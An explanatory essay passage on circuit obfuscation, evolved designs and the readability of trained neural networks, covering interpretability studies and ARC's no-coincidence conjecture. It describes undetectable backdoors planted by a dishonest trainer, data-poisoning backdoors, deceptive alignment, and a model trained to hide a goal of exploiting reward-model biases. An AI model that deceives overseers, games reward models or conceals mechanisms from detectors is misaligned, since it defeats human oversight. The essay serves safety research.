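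The new assumption is that no efficient reader can tell which of two methods produced a long, scrambled version of a circuit. The first method picks at random from all circuits of a certain length that compute the same function as the original. The second cuts the original in two and inserts a random circuit R followed by its reverse, which cancel out. It then picks a random long equivalent for everything up to the end of R, picks another for the rest, and joins them.

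Even if this assumption is false, there may be no efficient way to refute it, because nobody knows an efficient way to generate the circuits it describes. Even checking that a reversible circuit does nothing is infeasible in general. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that the general problem of comparing two such circuits is among the hardest in the class coNP, along with proving that a formula is never true.

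Random reversible circuits provide some of the supporting evidence. Timothy Gowers proved in 1996 that, with enough gates, their outputs on any fixed number of inputs look almost exactly random. *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and Kocurek, 2024) showed that circuits with a suitable layout can reach this kind of randomness in fewer layers than earlier constructions needed. But these results apply to an observer who sees only inputs and outputs. A reader who has the circuit can run it backwards one gate at a time, so a circuit whose outputs look random isn't necessarily obfuscated.

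Random rewriting also probably cannot turn a circuit into every equivalent circuit of the same size with a moderate number of simple rewrites. If it could, the list of rewrites from one circuit to another would be a short proof that the two are equivalent. Every true equivalence would have such a proof, which would imply that NP = coNP, and most complexity theorists believe that this is false. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (2023), by the same four researchers, argues that the equivalent circuits are divided into sectors, and that local rewriting cannot cross from one to another. Local mixing might still work if no efficient reader can tell circuits in different sectors apart.

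*Partial-indistinguishability obfuscation using braids* (2012) describes an earlier method with a similar limit, but its guarantee relies on no unproven assumption. The method uses rewriting rules to bring circuits into a standard form. Any two circuits that share a standard form become indistinguishable, but the method isn't guaranteed to hide other differences. It hides a circuit's history by standardizing the circuit, whereas local mixing is meant to hide it by adding disorder.

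The status of local mixing had changed little by September 2026. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) extends the approach to quantum circuits, but it assumes that local mixing is secure and leaves the design of secure rewriting rules to future work.

### A $10,000 test

In November 2024, the Ethereum Foundation, Phantom.zone and 0xPARC offered $10,000 to anyone who could undo an implementation of local mixing. They had generated a random program of 1,024 operations on 64 bits and expanded it to more than 200,000 operations. The task was to find an equivalent program with 1,024 operations or fewer.

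A programmer who writes as Killari describes the winning attack in *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* (2025). Killari made a table of every program with up to three operations and four variables, then used it to replace short stretches of the obfuscated program with their shortest equivalents. This alone more than halved the program. Randomly reordering operations that didn't affect each other exposed more stretches to shorten. Killari also simplified stretches with more variables by checking whether one variable could stand in for another. The program shrank to 1,023 operations, and later to fewer than 800.

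The program unsurprisingly ended up shorter than the original. Canetti and colleagues note that almost all long random circuits have shorter equivalents.

The attack resembles the one the kneading stage is supposed to prevent, and the organizers told Killari that a bug in their obfuscator had made the task easier. The attack therefore shows that this implementation was insecure, but not that the method is. Killari also says that one person's failure to break a repaired version would not show that it was secure.

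### How drift differs from local mixing

The most important difference is that a rewrite in local mixing leaves the output unchanged on every possible input, while a neutral mutation only leaves the score unchanged and so may alter any behavior that the tests don't reach. Drift would therefore tend to destroy an untested trigger before it could scramble it.

If the tests cover every input, as in Langdon's multiplexer runs, neutral changes preserve the whole function. But then there are few enough inputs that a reader can find out what the program does by listing all the outputs, though drift could still obscure how it works.

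The remaining possibility is that the design responds to a trigger that evolution tested but the reader doesn't know about. In an experiment, the researcher can look up the test cases. Nobody has a list of them for a genome, which may contain responses to rare conditions that killed many of the organism's ancestors and that no laboratory has reproduced.

Local mixing also rewrites the whole circuit, including the gates that compute its output, whereas drift in Langdon's runs hardly changed the working core. This kind of bloat resembles local mixing's inflationary stage without its kneading stage.

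Kneading would be difficult for ordinary mutation. In a reversible circuit where every wire counts as output, inserting, deleting or replacing a single working gate always changes the function. Several gates have to change at once to turn the two-gate version in the example above into the three-gate version. Canetti and colleagues' algorithm can make such a change in one step because it first searches for an exact equivalent. Blind search would usually have to pass through broken versions, which selection removes. Evolved programs have many neutral mutations because most of their operations lose information, whereas reversible gates lose none.

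Kneading also rewrites a circuit much more than crossover rewrote the programs in Langdon's runs. With 64 wires, a circuit of 17 million gates goes through a billion kneading steps, or about 64 per gate. In Langdon's runs of 100,000 generations, a line of descent went through about 100,000 crossovers, or two or three for each node in a tree of the typical final size, and nearly all of them fell in padding.

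Natural evolution has had far more time, and some of its drift changes working parts. The compensating changes in the fly enhancer for stripe 2 are closer to kneading than anything in Langdon's trees. Even so, biologists found a short rule that describes how the enhancer places the stripe. One reason may be that binding sites have graded effects that roughly add up, so a slightly stronger site can offset a slightly weaker one elsewhere. This lets the enhancer change gradually, but it also helps biologists study it one site at a time.

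*Is Boolean Obfuscation Easy?*, a blog post by Morris, suggests a scheme similar to local mixing and proposes a test: obfuscate a circuit that accepts a single 128-bit string and see how long an attacker needs to find the string. Morris gives no results. Researchers could test drift in a similar way. They could plant a plainly written trigger in an evolved program, include it among the test cases so that selection preserves it, and let the program evolve for many thousands of generations. Someone without the test cases would then try to find the trigger in the program.

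## What do the cases imply for trained neural networks?

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, measures its error (the loss), and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training with evolution, since both follow simple rules and produce intricate machinery. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, study a language model much as biologists study an organism. New instruments such as the microscope often advanced biology, and the researchers hope new tools will do the same for the study of neural networks.

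### How far researchers can read a language model

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its neurons are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate the layers that contain these neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and a feature often represents a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, their software graphs how the active features influenced one another and the answer, then removes the weaker links.

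The imitation needs correction terms that nobody can interpret. It also copies, without explaining, the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. Each graph is therefore only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one test, researchers gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model produced the names of other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it produced "Sacramento".

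The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this is a feed-forward loop, like those in *E. coli*. It can't filter out brief signals as the bacterium's loops can, because signals have no duration while the model computes a single word.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When it works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting follow-up tests.

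Arithmetic shows how much harder a large model is to read than a small one. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small network did modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles, so the sum wrapped around automatically. Other researchers then found that some networks use a different method. Researchers have given at least three accounts of how language models do arithmetic. One group attributes it to a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of small rules. Another found that language models use the angle method. Lindsey and colleagues found separate circuits for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. They also found that almost every prompt they examined activated several mechanisms in parallel, so all three accounts may be partly right.

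### Backdoors planted by a dishonest trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a network can hide a mechanism in it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the network on ordinary applications, because they almost never trigger the backdoor.

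Their first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, which anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored network changes its answer if part of the input is a valid signature. Someone who can only run the network cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. Examining the weights might reveal the signature check but, as with the password program, still wouldn't let them produce an input that passes it.

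The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly, but starts it from numbers that only look random. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of network, in which the inner weights stay random and training adjusts only the last layer. They leave open whether the result extends to other training methods.

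### When nobody plants anything

The second construction requires someone to choose the starting numbers dishonestly. An honest trainer is unlikely to pick such numbers by accident, and if one did, nobody would hold the key. Some networks can conceal a mechanism, but that does not show that training tends to produce them. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes that a pathological pair of mechanisms that nobody can tell apart may interest only theorists.

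An attacker who controls only some of the training examples has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels each example according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If training can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get a network that recognizes triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the training data.

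Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attacker and the defender succeeded. When the secret turned the rule into a problem related to the noisy-equation problem from cryptography, neither did better than chance. In Leslie Valiant's model, evolution has a similar limit on what it can find.

Honest training resembles Kaneko's case because nobody writes a secret directly into the weights. But the defender in Kaneko's argument already has examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights alone does not provide them. If a network acquires a dangerous rule by accident, people may not know any input that triggers it. The defender also gets only a working copy of the rule, which can help block triggers but does not explain how the network recognizes them.

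### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a conjecture that applies more directly to designs nobody planted. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman starts from Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect somebody to find an explanation.

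ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, the kind that researchers use in obfuscation by random rewriting. Take a circuit with 3n wires, and call it exceptional if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs of this kind. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each would have about one chance in 2^n of giving such an output, and the probability that none did would be about

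(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect 1,024 of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The probability that none do is about 1 in 10^445. But some circuits have no such outputs for an obvious reason. If a circuit just has a NOT gate on every wire, for example, zeros at the end of the input always become ones.

According to the conjecture, every exceptional circuit has a checkable reason for being exceptional. More precisely, there is an efficient procedure that takes a circuit and a short hint. Every exceptional circuit has a hint that makes the procedure accept, but 99 percent of random circuits have none.

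The remaining 1 percent allows the checker some errors. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires alone and thoroughly scrambles the others. It has about a 37 percent chance of being exceptional, so the checker must accept a hint that identifies the idle wires, even though most such circuits are not exceptional. The existence of a checker that was never wrong would imply that NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers also believe is false.

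If the conjecture is true, extremely improbable behaviour always leaves a trace in a circuit's structure, even if nobody designed the circuit. People might still be unable to find or understand the trace, since the conjecture is only that a short hint exists, and ARC doesn't expect humans to be able to read its explanations. The hint for an obfuscated circuit, for example, could consist of the original circuit, that circuit's hint, and a record of the scrambling steps.

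Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to an ARC researcher commenting on *a computational no coincidence principle*, a discussion-site copy of the post. One commenter argued that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof, and that the chosen property is so improbable that we shouldn't expect chance to produce even one exceptional circuit. ARC also sampled small exceptional circuits and found an obvious reason in each, but nobody knows whether this remains true for large ones.

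Another commenter asked whether a compressed lookup table of the training data would count as an explanation of a network's low loss. ARC answered roughly yes, because an explanation would have to include, for example, the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". An explanation of a language model could therefore be enormous, and the commenter doubted that it would help with the harder parts of making AI safe.

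Later work has extended the conjecture without settling it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose using neural networks with random weights instead of reversible circuits. For this to work, the network's outputs for different inputs must be almost independent. They show that this requires the activation function, the nonlinear step at each neuron, to average zero over normally distributed inputs.

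The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails this condition because its average is about 0.4. After one ReLU layer, signals from two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32, and further layers make them more alike. Subtracting the average from the function's output solves the problem. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the original conjecture is false, we should expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models. However, trained networks are far from random, and for most activation functions Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem requires networks whose width grows exponentially with depth.

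### Where training differs from evolution

Mutations are random, but training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient). Following the gradient finds improvements much faster than random mutation does. Random mutations also soon destroy most untested behaviour, but if a weight in a network has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero and following the gradient leaves it unchanged. A mechanism that never acts on the training examples could therefore last longer in a network than in an evolving population. Training could still degrade it, because many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, and the mechanism may share weights with others that do affect the loss.

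Both kinds of search seem to favour simple behaviour. Dunbar and Aaronson cite evidence that ReLU networks are biased towards simple functions, as random programs are. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) discusses a theory that predicts a simpler, less accurate model can be favoured over a more accurate but more complex one. It argues that training a powerful AI to follow complex human values could therefore produce a simplistic and dangerous substitute for them.

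Engineers choose a network's size before training, so the network can't bloat as Langdon's program trees did. But many researchers think neurons respond to unrelated things partly because of superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Someone reading a network therefore has less padding to remove than someone reading an evolved program, but may have to separate more functions that share the same parts.

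A network is also easier to describe completely than Thompson's circuit. Its weights and code specify the whole calculation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. There is therefore no hidden timer to look for, although something can still be concealed in a complete description.

Researchers can record every intermediate value in a network, change any weight, and repeat a run as often as they like, which nobody can do with a fly embryo. But complete recordings were not enough for Jonas and Kording to understand a microprocessor, so researchers also need to choose the right experiments.

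Networks may be harder to read than genomes in one respect, because nothing shaped genomes to mislead biologists. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that training has heavily optimized a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. The main fear is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing other goals. Training could also favor concealment in a model without such goals. If developers penalize whatever a detector flags, they favor mechanisms that the detector misses, much as parasites in Salathé and Soyer's simulations favored hosts that could tolerate the loss of a protein.

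Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One bias favored chocolate in recipes, and when someone asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant. Most of the influence towards "Chocolate" bypassed these features, but suppressing them still made the model answer with vegetables instead. Lindsey and colleagues already knew what the hidden goal was, which made it much easier to recognize.

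### Explaining a behaviour and ruling one out

The evolved circuits and programs give some reason for optimism that people can explain what a trained network does. Analysts explained many of these designs, and networks are easier to experiment on than Thompson's chip. But AI developers also want to know that a model will never do certain things, which is harder to establish.

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test with 10 million random prompts would miss it about 90 percent of the time, but a service that answered a billion prompts would produce it about ten times. Reading the weights could in principle reveal the mechanism responsible before the behaviour occurs. However, each graph that Lindsey and colleagues draw describes a single prompt. To find the mechanism with such graphs, a researcher would need either a prompt that triggers it or some sign of it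 in ordinary conversations, like the constantly active bias features. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem with their current methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes how the Alignment Research Center is trying to get more assurance by combining the study of a network's internals with formal verification. The center hopes to calculate from the weights how often a catastrophic behaviour would occur, without waiting for an example. Obfuscated weights could defeat any analysis of the finished network, so the center plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. The Avida researchers used similar records to trace how EQU had evolved.

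So far, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a method that estimates the average output of certain networks more efficiently than random sampling does. That advantage holds on average over networks with random weights, but training produces unusual, highly structured weights. The ARC researcher says the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
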